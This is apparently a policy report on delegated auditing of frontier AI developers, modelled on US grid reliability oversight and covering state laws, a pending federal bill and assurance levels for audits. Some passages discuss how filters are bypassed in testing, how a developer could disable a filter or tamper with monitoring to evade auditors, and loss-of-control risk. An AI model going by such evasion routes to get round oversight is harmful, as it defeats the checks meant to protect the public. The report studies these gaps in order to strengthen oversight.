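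FERC can also act on serious possible violations without waiting for a regional entity, as it did after a blackout in Florida on 26 February 2008. An engineer at Florida Power & Light had switched off a second level of protection without telling the dispatcher on duty. Neither the operator in the company's control centre nor the coordinator responsible for the wider grid knew that any protection was off. In 2009 the company agreed with FERC and NERC to pay a $25 million civil penalty.

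### The agreement and the money

A written contract defines each regional entity's powers. Texas RE, which covers the main Texas grid, signed its current five-year agreement with NERC in November 2025, and the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. Before any renewal, NERC must audit Texas RE to confirm that it still qualifies, and FERC must approve. A side that breaches the agreement has 30 days to fix the breach, or up to 90 if the fix takes longer, before the other can terminate. Disputes go to negotiators, then to the two chief executives, and normally to FERC if they still disagree. Texas RE must keep working during a dispute.

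The agreement also protects the delegated body from its supervisor. NERC cannot impose significant new duties that are missing from an approved budget unless Texas RE consents. NERC also needs Texas RE's consent, or a ruling from FERC, to change its rulebook in a way that conflicts with the agreement. If a FERC order materially changes Texas RE's rights or obligations, Texas RE can leave the agreement on a year's notice.

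Electricity consumers pay for the system through charges on their suppliers. According to MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment*, each regional entity's budget needs approval from its own board, then NERC's board, and then FERC, which usually decides in October or November. NERC, the regional entities and a western advisory body had a combined budget of $279.3 million in 2024, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves ERO 2024 Budgets*. The 2026 total is 5.2 percent higher than 2025's, according to the American Public Power Association.

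Fines provide very little of a regional entity's funding. Texas RE (2026) budgeted for $19.8 million from consumer charges this year and $429,600 from penalties. Penalty money normally reduces the next year's charges, so a regional entity cannot enlarge its budget by fining more. The funding also protects it from pressure by the companies it audits, because they cannot switch to a more lenient auditor, as an AI developer that hires its own auditor under the Illinois Act can.

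### What changed in twenty years

At first the regional entities treated every violation alike. Even a trivial violation that carried no fine required a settlement agreement, supporting evidence, a repair plan and certificates. FERC added to the work in 2008 by deciding to examine settlements as closely as contested penalties. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations that year, and a backlog soon built up.

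Over the next decade, NERC and FERC worked out which violations could be handled with less work. From 2011, NERC recorded many minor violations as short spreadsheet entries if the company had already fixed them. In 2015, FERC accepted a risk-based system. Regional entities now tailor each audit to the danger a company poses to the grid, and companies with good internal controls can log their own minor violations.

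FERC has been much less flexible about what it and the public can see. In 2015 it refused to let NERC keep the most minor violations off the public record, and in 2017 it refused again for self-logged ones. In 2022 it rejected a plan to replace monthly reports of such violations with occasional samples. It also refused to drop the minimum audit frequency for the most important grid operators. The regional entities could spend less effort on small violations, but they still had to report them. This seems a sensible rule for any delegated scheme, because a supervisor that sees only serious cases cannot tell whether its delegates have classified the rest correctly.

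Consistency between regions has been harder to achieve. FERC said at the start that procedures should be the same everywhere unless regional facts, "other than custom", required a difference. In 2013 it noted that the regional entities had each developed their own tools for handling minor violations, without enough coordination to produce consistent results. In 2021, fifteen years after certifying NERC, FERC found that NERC had failed to complete its oversight audits of the regional entities.

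In its latest checks, FERC looked at a sample of minor violations from October 2023 to September 2024 and found no big problems, according to a brief summary in PRIA's *FERC Approves NERC's Electric Grid Enforcement Programs Review* (2025). Such a review can show that staff handled the cases properly, but it is weak evidence that the grid is safer. FERC said in 2014 that the spreadsheet programme's direct benefit to reliability was difficult to gauge, and ten years later it was still ordering NERC to develop better measures of performance. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association, Large Public Power Council and Transmission Access Policy Study Group (2026) asked NERC to tie its spending to measurable results.

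The number of regional entities has also fallen, from eight to six. The Southwest Power Pool, whose enforcement staff oversaw a regional grid that the organisation itself operated, gave up its enforcement role in 2018. Florida's regional entity closed in 2019. The companies they had supervised moved to the remaining regional entities. Because every region enforces NERC's standards, a company that changes regions keeps mostly the same obligations, which makes a failing or conflicted delegate easier to replace.

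### Has self-regulation worked?

Macey, Welton and Wiseman, in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that it no longer does. They accept that NERC did an admirable job for decades, under conditions that suited self-regulation. Utilities were regulated monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability from customers, plus a profit. They had good reason to monitor neighbouring utilities, and regulators knew whom to blame for blackouts.

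Competition has since blurred that responsibility, and wind and solar power need different expertise. NERC relies on the companies in its market for most data and modelling, and many of the experts come from utilities with conventional power plants. Macey and colleagues think that this makes NERC favour the plants its members already own, and that its outdated standards help justify market rules that disadvantage renewables. They want more direct government oversight.

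Their most serious example is the February 2021 blackout in Texas and other parts of the South and Midwest. The Texas comptroller estimated that the storm killed at least 210 people. NERC had explained in detail how power equipment failed during a cold spell in 2014, but grid operators in Texas ignored its recommendations. The industry's experts had understood the danger, so the failure was in making the remedy voluntary. They also cite a tenfold rise in major outages between the mid-1980s and 2012, but this is weaker evidence against NERC because it had no legal powers for much of that period.

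First and Faugust defend the model by pointing to the failures that NERC's standards were written to prevent. No tree has set off a cascading blackout in twenty years, although they allow that this may be "sheer luck". Large blackouts still happened in 2008 and 2011, and both involved operators who did not know the state of their own systems, as in 2003. First and Faugust also point out that FERC steps in when the industry is slow, and has pushed NERC to write standards for extreme weather and for wind and solar plants. Both are lawyers at FERC, so they are partly judging their own agency's work, though they write in their own names.

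The critics have the stronger case on rule-writing. A regulator has delegated too much if it repeatedly has to order an industry to write standards and then wait for the industry to vote on them. But the critics object mainly to the content of NERC's standards and forecasts, which gives much less reason to stop regional entities from checking compliance, such as whether a company has trimmed its trees.

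### Copying the model for AI

Christopher Covino proposes applying the electricity grid model to AI in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. A body created by AI developers would write and enforce the standards, and a technically competent agency would approve them and request new ones. He suggests the body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. He wants obligations on both the companies that build AI and the banks and hospitals that use it, and compares regulating only the users to regulating drivers but not carmakers.

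Covino's main argument is political. Writing in or after the summer of 2024, he expected Republicans and industry lobbyists to block any federal agency with power to write and enforce AI standards. He thought they would accept self-regulation more readily, because Republicans had sponsored a bill, with industry support, to create a non-government cybersecurity regulator for water utilities. This argument is weaker now that a Republican has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes federally set minimum requirements. Covino recognises the risks of industry capture and lax standards, and he wants strong oversight and a voice for civil society. He also says nobody is ready for such a scheme today.

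Covino's article covers FERC and NERC but not the regional entities, which do most of the checking. Including them would make the comparison harder to defend.

The grid has far more companies to supervise than frontier AI does. For most of the past twenty years, NERC's registry has listed between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, or more than 200 for each of today's six regional entities, and it recently passed 1,800. If six regions divided the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count, some would have only one to inspect. Each region would still need specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning.

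Funding an auditing body would be less of a problem than keeping it independent of the developers who pay for it. If eight developers split the cost of a body as expensive as the whole NERC system was in 2024, each would owe about $35 million a year, or 0.7 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. But eight payers could bargain with the body in a way that millions of electricity consumers cannot, so a national authority would have to set the levy and collect it whether or not the developers liked the audit results.

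Developers also have less reason than utilities to police one another. A utility's failure can spread through the grid and damage its neighbour's equipment, whereas the computers of Larkfield's rivals keep running if its filter fails. The rivals have some interest in Larkfield's safety because a disaster might bring strict regulation on all of them, but they might also hope to win its customers.

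AI lacks the natural territories that electricity has. A company falls under Texas RE if it connects to the main Texas grid, and it can't easily move its power lines. Larkfield might have its head office in California, train its models in Texas and sell to customers in every state. If its region depended on its head office, Larkfield could move that office to the state with the most lenient inspectors, which would be a form of auditor shopping. If it depended on the data centre, the company could train its next model somewhere else. If it depended on where customers are, every region could claim the right to inspect the same filter.

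The slowness of the grid system would also be a problem. In 2022 FERC told NERC to bring more wind and solar plants under its standards, but it did not approve the new registration criteria until 2024. FERC (2026) approved one version of a cybersecurity standard at the same time as it approved, in a separate decision, the version that would replace it. Penalties would also come late. If Larkfield switched off its filter in March and its case took 11 months, the grid average in 2013, the penalty would arrive the following February, when customers might already be using a different model. An AI scheme would need a separate power to order immediate repairs.

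The grid model works better across borders. NERC also covers much of Canada and the northern part of Baja California in Mexico. FERC has no authority over Canadian regulators, who have set up parallel arrangements that recognise NERC. Several governments can therefore rely on one technical body while keeping their own legal powers. A similar arrangement for AI could save a developer from having similar audits in several friendly countries, but it would not affect a developer in a country that refused to take part. The governments that recognise NERC also share a physical network and suffer from each other's blackouts, whereas they have no such shared equipment to protect in AI.

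### What a region could be

States are the most obvious candidates. Under a common national standard, the national authority could sign an agreement with a state agency much like the one between NERC and Texas RE. The agreement would run for a fixed term, with an audit before renewal. The state would report every violation, however small, and its penalties would take effect unless the national authority intervened within 30 days. This would give states a larger role than some proposals, which would let state attorneys general sue under a federal law. Using public agencies would also avoid some of the constitutional doubts about private enforcers.

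California, New York and Illinois would be sensible places to start, since their laws already share most definitions. To prevent auditor shopping, the national authority would assign each developer to one lead state, and the other states would have to accept that state's findings. The national authority would need enough staff to take over if a state withdrew or gave in to pressure from a large local employer.

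States might still want stricter standards, and the grid agreement leaves some room for them. Texas RE may use any other authority it has to adopt its own requirements, if they are consistent with the national standards and do not make the grid less reliable elsewhere. This would be harder to do for AI because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If one state demanded a stronger filter, Larkfield might find it easier to install it nationwide than to run two versions, and that state would in effect have set the national rule.

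A region could also be a country or a group of countries. The European Union could have used its national regulators as regional entities for general-purpose models, but it gave supervision of those models to one AI Office. With so few developers, a single supervisor is probably the better choice for the United States as well.

If the national authority still wanted several delegated bodies, it could divide the work by type of risk. One body would check safeguards against biological weapons at every developer, another would check cyber safeguards, and a third would check the security of model weights. Each would need only one kind of specialist and could compare all developers in its area, and no developer could escape a strict inspector by moving its head office. Some cases would involve two bodies. If a thief stole Larkfield's weights and removed the biological filter, the security and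 biology inspectors would each have part of the evidence, and the national authority would have to put one of them in charge.

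## Setting the standard and the depth of the audit

Delegated auditing depends on competent auditors reaching the same answer, as two inspectors would when measuring the distance between a branch and a power line. If two auditors can read a requirement differently, a developer can hire the more lenient one without anybody breaking a rule, and the national authority loses a way of checking the auditors. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. If the standard were vague and the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the earlier assessor had been careless or had interpreted the standard differently.

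### One requirement, two versions

Suppose the law required Larkfield to "maintain effective safeguards against biological misuse". One auditor could reasonably pass the company after finding that its filter works, while another could reasonably fail the company after learning that testers got past the filter 11 times in 500 attempts.

A checkable version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

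> By 1 March 2028, and again after any change to the model or the filter, outside testers must try 500 harmful requests from a set that the national authority keeps secret. The developer may sell access to the model only if the filter blocks at least 490 of them. The developer must keep the testers' signed record of every request and result, and traffic logs showing that the same version of the filter scanned every customer conversation.

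Eleven misses now mean a fail, whichever auditor counts them. But someone still had to decide that ten misses were tolerable, even though a determined attacker needs only one. A filter could also do well on the 500 requests and badly against a method that nobody thought to include. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and they want auditors to define their own metrics instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. The authority can still fix the pass mark and the evidence required, while auditors add their own attacks and report those results separately.

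### The tests in Illinois and in the federal bill

The Illinois General Assembly created an audit that covers everything in one section of the Act. Besides compliance with the framework, the auditor must check whether the developer published its risk summaries when it released a model, whether it sent the state its assessments of internal use (normally every three months), and whether it published and justified any material change to its framework within 30 days. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor might have to examine a claim about the filter in a Larkfield press release. The audit does not directly cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is in a different section.

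The assessment of internal controls has to cover whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Latham & Watkins suggests this could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents and a controlled process for changing the framework. At Larkfield the auditor might ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release, and what happened next.

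Under both the Illinois text and the federal bill, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any "material deviations". Neither text defines these phrases. If Larkfield's filter failed for six hours in a year, it was running 99.9 percent of the time. One auditor might call the lapse trivial, and another might object that six hours is long enough to get a recipe. The texts also don't specify what period a compliance audit must cover. The duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have little history to examine.

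| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; duty begins 1 January 2028 | Pending bill | Pending bill |
| Developers covered | Gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
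| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework and meet its disclosure duties? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep the risk below the benefits? |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Source of the benchmark | Mostly the developer | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The bill's general test, applied with methods that each assessor proposes |

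The federal amounts are three-year totals that include affiliates, so a company with steady revenue of $1.7 billion a year would pass the $5 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. This could create a gap in coverage because, as ARI notes, more efficient training may let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power.

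Adequacy assessments would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells. The assessor would have to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because the model had shown new abilities. By contrast, an annual audit of Larkfield could remain on its website for months after the facts had changed.

The weak point is that each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests and metrics. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate, but two licensed assessors could still measure the same safeguard differently. This has some merit while nobody knows which tests are best. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make every assessor run a common set of tests alongside its own.

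### The developer that promises little

Suppose Larkfield finds 200 hours of outside testing expensive. It could change its framework to promise only that it "will test the filter before release", publish the change citing a need for flexibility, and still pass its next compliance audit. The Illinois Act does not prevent this. ARI objects that none of the current state laws guarantees that a framework is adequate.

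Legal risk makes the problem worse. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A careful lawyer might well conclude that Larkfield should promise as little as it can.

Cooley also expects AI audits to involve verifying whether safeguards work. The Illinois Act does not require this. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The auditor can check that Larkfield held such a review, but Larkfield decides what counts as adequate.

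Defenders of compliance audits can reply that there is no agreed measure of adequacy yet, and the evidence on testing supports them. According to Brundage and colleagues, benchmarks have quality problems, may include questions that models have already seen in training, and may not measure what they are meant to. Red-teaming results depend on the attackers' skill. Companies and evaluators rarely publish a substantive account of the threats they are testing for.

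The result of the federal bill's test of benefits against risks can depend heavily on a guess. Suppose Larkfield's model would save 300 lives a year through better medicine but might enable an epidemic that killed a million people. An assessor who puts the yearly chance of the epidemic at 1 in 10,000 expects 100 deaths a year and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 expects 1,000 and fails it. Neither has much evidence to persuade the other, since no such epidemic has happened.

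This justifies starting with compliance but not limiting audits to it. People who disagree about the exact chance of an epidemic may still agree that a company should not release a model with expert knowledge of virology until an outsider has tested its safeguards. A government can therefore prohibit plainly inadequate practices before it settles how much risk is acceptable.

### What federal minimum standards would add

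The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to address every subject that the bill lists for frameworks, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The bill does not specify how strict the requirements must be, so an Under Secretary could require 200 hours of outside testing or issue a rule that does little more than repeat the bill's headings.

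ARI's blueprint is more specific about what a framework must contain. It would cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of human control.

For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to state its thresholds for action, in terms of model behaviour or test results, and the point at which it would notify the government. The framework would include conditions for stopping development or deployment. Larkfield could no longer write that it would respond "appropriately" to a failed filter test, and would have to name the result that triggered a response.

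ARI defines adequacy as meeting the federal standards currently in force. If those standards contain clear thresholds, this is much easier to check than a balance of benefits and risks. The officials who write the thresholds then make the hard judgment, so auditors do not have to repeat it at each company.

Under ARI's plan, the public's margin of safety could never fall from one review to the next. If the minimum included 200 hours of outside testing, Larkfield could not save money by dropping its promise to do that testing. If a company proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the government could also require it of everyone. Some developers might welcome this as a way to make their rivals spend more on safety, but others might keep a good practice quiet so that it didn't become compulsory. If safety science had advanced, officials could relax a technical rule as long as the margin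 stayed the same. This assumes that somebody can measure the margin.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with a clear standard may still see too little of the company to apply it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The level is separate from how strict the standard is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, or that the company has kept weak promises.

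| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Standard tests found no evidence of a given dangerous capability |
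| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months at least | Some view of the models' internals; sample logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | The company followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | Full access to models, processes and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
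| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new tricks | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Suppose Larkfield quietly switches off the filter for one large customer. An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks testing the main product and finds that the filter works, but probably misses the exception. An AAL-2 auditor reads sample logs and interviews engineers, and will find the exception if the sample includes that customer or an engineer mentions it. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring should show the unfiltered traffic unless Larkfield has tampered with the monitoring. An AAL-4 audit would be designed to catch the tampering as well.

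Brundage and colleagues call the AAL-1 auditor's mistake an abstraction error. The finding about the main product is true, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a finding about the company. A true finding can also mislead when Larkfield changes a setting after the audit, or when the public product is secure but the servers that store the model's weights are not. The audit report therefore has to state which versions, settings and parts of the company the auditor examined.

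### Which level for which developer

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might be the companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. The paper does not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for any group, but it says the leading companies should help test the methods.

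In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if auditors and companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. These last two dates were little more than guesses, and the paper called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 apparently infeasible at the time.

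Practice at the end of 2025 was far behind even the modest recommendations. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators usually looked at a model once and seldom examined the company's safety culture or controls, and developers sometimes published evaluators' results without naming the evaluators. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, so this is partly a judgment on colleagues' work. AAL-1, the recommended minimum, was also the highest level anyone had reached, and an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

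The Illinois Act requires the auditor to assess controls across the company, but an AAL-1 audit can establish little beyond the one system it covers. An auditor who took the duty seriously would need something closer to AAL-2, with months of work and interviews in several departments. The Act does not set a level or a minimum duration, but it does require the report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and an expert could roughly work out the level from that description. It would be simpler for state guidance to ask auditors to name the level and list what they accepted without checking.

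A shortage of skilled auditors and developers' reluctance to open their systems are likely to be bigger obstacles than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Under the federal bill, a company must have spent $1 billion on AI over three years to count as large. Three annual audits at $1 million each would come to 0.3 percent of that.

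### Standards that auditors could borrow

The Illinois Act requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but it does not name any. Larkfield could choose which ones to cite.

One candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. Certification bodies already check organisations against it, and it would suit the part of an Illinois audit that deals with internal controls. But it is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including hospitals and banks, and each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It contains no threshold for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities and no rule about when to halt a release. A certificate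 would show that Larkfield had an orderly process for making decisions about the filter, even if that process had produced a weak filter.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to what an auditor of catastrophic risk needs. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, which predates the Illinois Act, the Code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York disclosure laws fully cover only information security and partly cover the other two. The Code only partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, but these mostly fall outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk.

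The Code's more serious omission is again that it sets no pass mark. Developers who sign it define their own levels of risk and justify what they consider acceptable. An auditor using the Code could check that Larkfield had considered the danger of a pathogen and explained its decision, but the Code does not specify how often the filter may fail.

Other candidates cover less. Latham & Watkins mentions SOC 2 reporting, which covers how a company protects data, as a neighbouring field from which auditors might come. SOC 2 could help with the security of model weights, but it was not designed to test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum has published some early best practices for outside assessments, but its members are the developers that auditors would check.

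A national authority could use ISO/IEC 42001 for internal controls and the EU Code for the list of risks, and write the missing thresholds itself. It could start with thresholds for things auditors can already count, such as the share of customer traffic that passes through a filter, the hours of outside testing before release, and the number of employees who can copy the model's weights.

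## Licensing and accrediting the auditors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but the state does not check the auditors. California, which plans to check auditors but does not require anyone to hire them, has until the same day to decide what makes an auditor competent. The pending FRONTIER Act would both require developers to hire an auditor and provide for checking the auditors, but only for the adequacy assessments of very large developers.

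### From application to withdrawal

Suppose Calder, an invented firm of 12 people, wants to audit safeguards against biological misuse, including Larkfield's filter. A complete admission scheme would take it through nine steps:

1. Calder applies, naming its owners, clients and senior staff and the kind of audit it wants to do. A firm that Larkfield secretly owned would have to lie here, and the lie would later be a reason to remove it.
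2. It proves its competence. This screens out a general consultancy that has never worked with a virologist.
3. Experts review its methods. A firm with excellent staff might still plan to use only public test questions, which Larkfield's model may have seen in training.
4. It passes a security check. Calder will hold a list of requests that get past the filter, and a careless auditor could leak it.
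5. It carries out a trial audit, or the authority's assessors watch it audit a real client. Some firms look good on paper and miss things in practice.
6. The authority grants permission for a defined kind of work, so that Calder cannot drift into inspecting the security of model weights, about which it knows nothing.
7. After a fixed term, Calder has to qualify again. Its two virologists may have left by then, or its tests may be out of date.
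8. If a serious doubt arises, the authority suspends Calder, which can take no new clients during the investigation.
9. If the doubt proves justified, the authority withdraws permission. It also has to decide which of Calder's old reports somebody should check again.

The trial is probably the most informative step. For frontier AI, the authority could invent a developer's records and plant 20 faults in them, such as a six-hour filter failure or an "outside" tester who is really an employee. If Calder found 18 and a rival found nine, the authority would have evidence of their relative skill that no list of qualifications could provide. It would need new faults for each round of applicants, because the old ones would leak. The California laws, the Illinois Act and the federal bill do not require a trial, but California could add one to its designation criteria, and the Under Secretary could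 do so by regulation.

### California's register

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, run by the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

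To register, Calder would give its name and contact details, the California laws under which it works, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It would also file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It could redact trade secrets.

The Act does not require the agency to judge whether the procedure is any good. Calder could hold no certifications, honestly describe a poor method and still receive a registration number. The Act does require auditors to assign people who together have the necessary skills, and to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. But the agency can investigate only after a complaint, so it may never examine an auditor whom nobody reports.

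The state can remove an auditor from the register for any violation, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Removal would end Calder's business in covered audits. The register is therefore close to a licence that the state can revoke, although it doesn't test auditors before they join and keeps almost nobody out at the start.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the Act's rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. In 2025 the Board warned that the bill could lead to inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators. Treating accountants separately reduces the overlap, but the Board, whose expertise is in accounting, might have to decide whether an accounting firm knew enough virology to audit Larkfield's filter.

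### California's designated verifiers

SB 813 provides for a test of competence. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

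An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether it has people with enough technical expertise, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. In deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation, the agency must consider:

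- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity is on this list but not among the minimum criteria for admission. Calder could lose its designation for leaking its list of successful attacks, even though it might never have had to show that its computers were secure. The agency can add a cybersecurity requirement when it writes the criteria.

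Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to the details in its application, as well as any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to include the IVO's findings, so legislators may not learn whether an IVO has ever found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

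SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California. As of summer 2026, no California bill requiring independent AI audits had become law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The analysis lists several bills that began with compulsory audits and lost them before passage, including SB 53, the state's frontier disclosure law.

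The first IVOs will therefore depend on developers that want a credential or need an auditor for Illinois. Larkfield could sensibly choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit, because designation would be official evidence of competence. But California may not have designated anyone in time for the first Illinois audits. It is also unclear whether an auditor working only under Illinois law would need to register under AB 1405, which requires auditors to list the California laws they work under.

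The Legislature cut much of SB 813 before passing it. Under the June 2026 version, a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety, and IVOs would have applied the advanced set. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields involved. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor its standards. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

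An earlier draft also limited designations to three-year renewable terms, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted text sets no term. The omission looks like a mistake, because an agency can decline to renew a mediocre auditor much more easily than prove a case for suspension. The agency still has to develop the application requirements, and could try to include a fixed term in them.

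### The dispute over timing

As it stood in July 2025, AB 1405 would have opened auditor enrolment in 2027. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told senators that the bill was "premature" because the field had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality. She expected a register without clear standards to encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The bill's sponsor argued that it would make auditors accountable without making audits compulsory, and the head of the Transparency Coalition called it "a good first step". These quotations come from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) independently records the objection that the bill was premature.

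The two sides largely agreed that AI auditing was undeveloped. The Chamber and three other industry groups called it "virtually non-existent", and the software trade association BSA called it "immature". On the other side, TechEquity Action told the Senate that auditing was a relatively new field that needed structure and standards to grow, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Oakland Privacy expected people to enter the new market anyway and thought a register would help companies find them.

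Supporters believed a register would help create a profession, whereas the Chamber wanted the profession's standards set first. The Chamber's coalition weakened its case by describing AB 1405 as a mandatory auditing regime, because the bill doesn't require any company to buy an audit. In its letter, the coalition also wanted auditors to have certified credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. Those are features of a strict licensing system, so the letter is a better argument for a stronger law than for no law.

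The final Act addressed some of the critics' objections by moving the start to 2029, requiring auditors to refer to the standards they use and giving accountants a separate route. The Chamber's warning still applies to anyone who mistakes a registration number for a sign of quality. AB 1405 requires the state's website to disclaim any recommendation or endorsement, but auditors must also show their number on every advertisement, and clients may well notice the number more than the disclaimer.

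### Competence without a licence

In Illinois, an auditor shows its "demonstrated competence" only to the developer hiring it. The FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance audits is slightly more specific. The auditor would need experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, though one expert on a short contract might be enough.

Illinois officials can judge an auditor's competence only after the audit. The audit report must list the people involved, describe the methods and include the lead auditor's signature. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can obtain the report. They might learn from it that Larkfield's auditor had sent three accountants to inspect a biological filter, but neither office could stop that auditor from doing the next year's audit.

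The White House Accord has a similar gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises it because it calls for outside assessment without defining who is qualified to do it. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business, but her account of the skills involved is still useful. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Neither background prepares someone to assess a whole company, so an authority could license firms for particular kinds of work or require teams that combine the two.

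### The federal licence

The June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have required a licensed IVO to check both a large developer's compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The July bill requires a licence only for adequacy assessments. These involve harder judgments, so scarce licensing staff are better used on the auditors who make them.

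The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. Besides its tests and metrics, an applicant's plan would have to cover:

- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- which subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its own people and of any subcontractor.

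The rules would set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could reject Calder's methods for reasons that a generalist official would miss. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not list the applicant's own cybersecurity among the subjects of the licensing rules, though the Under Secretary could add it.

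The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on several grounds, including a materially misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying out the remedy.

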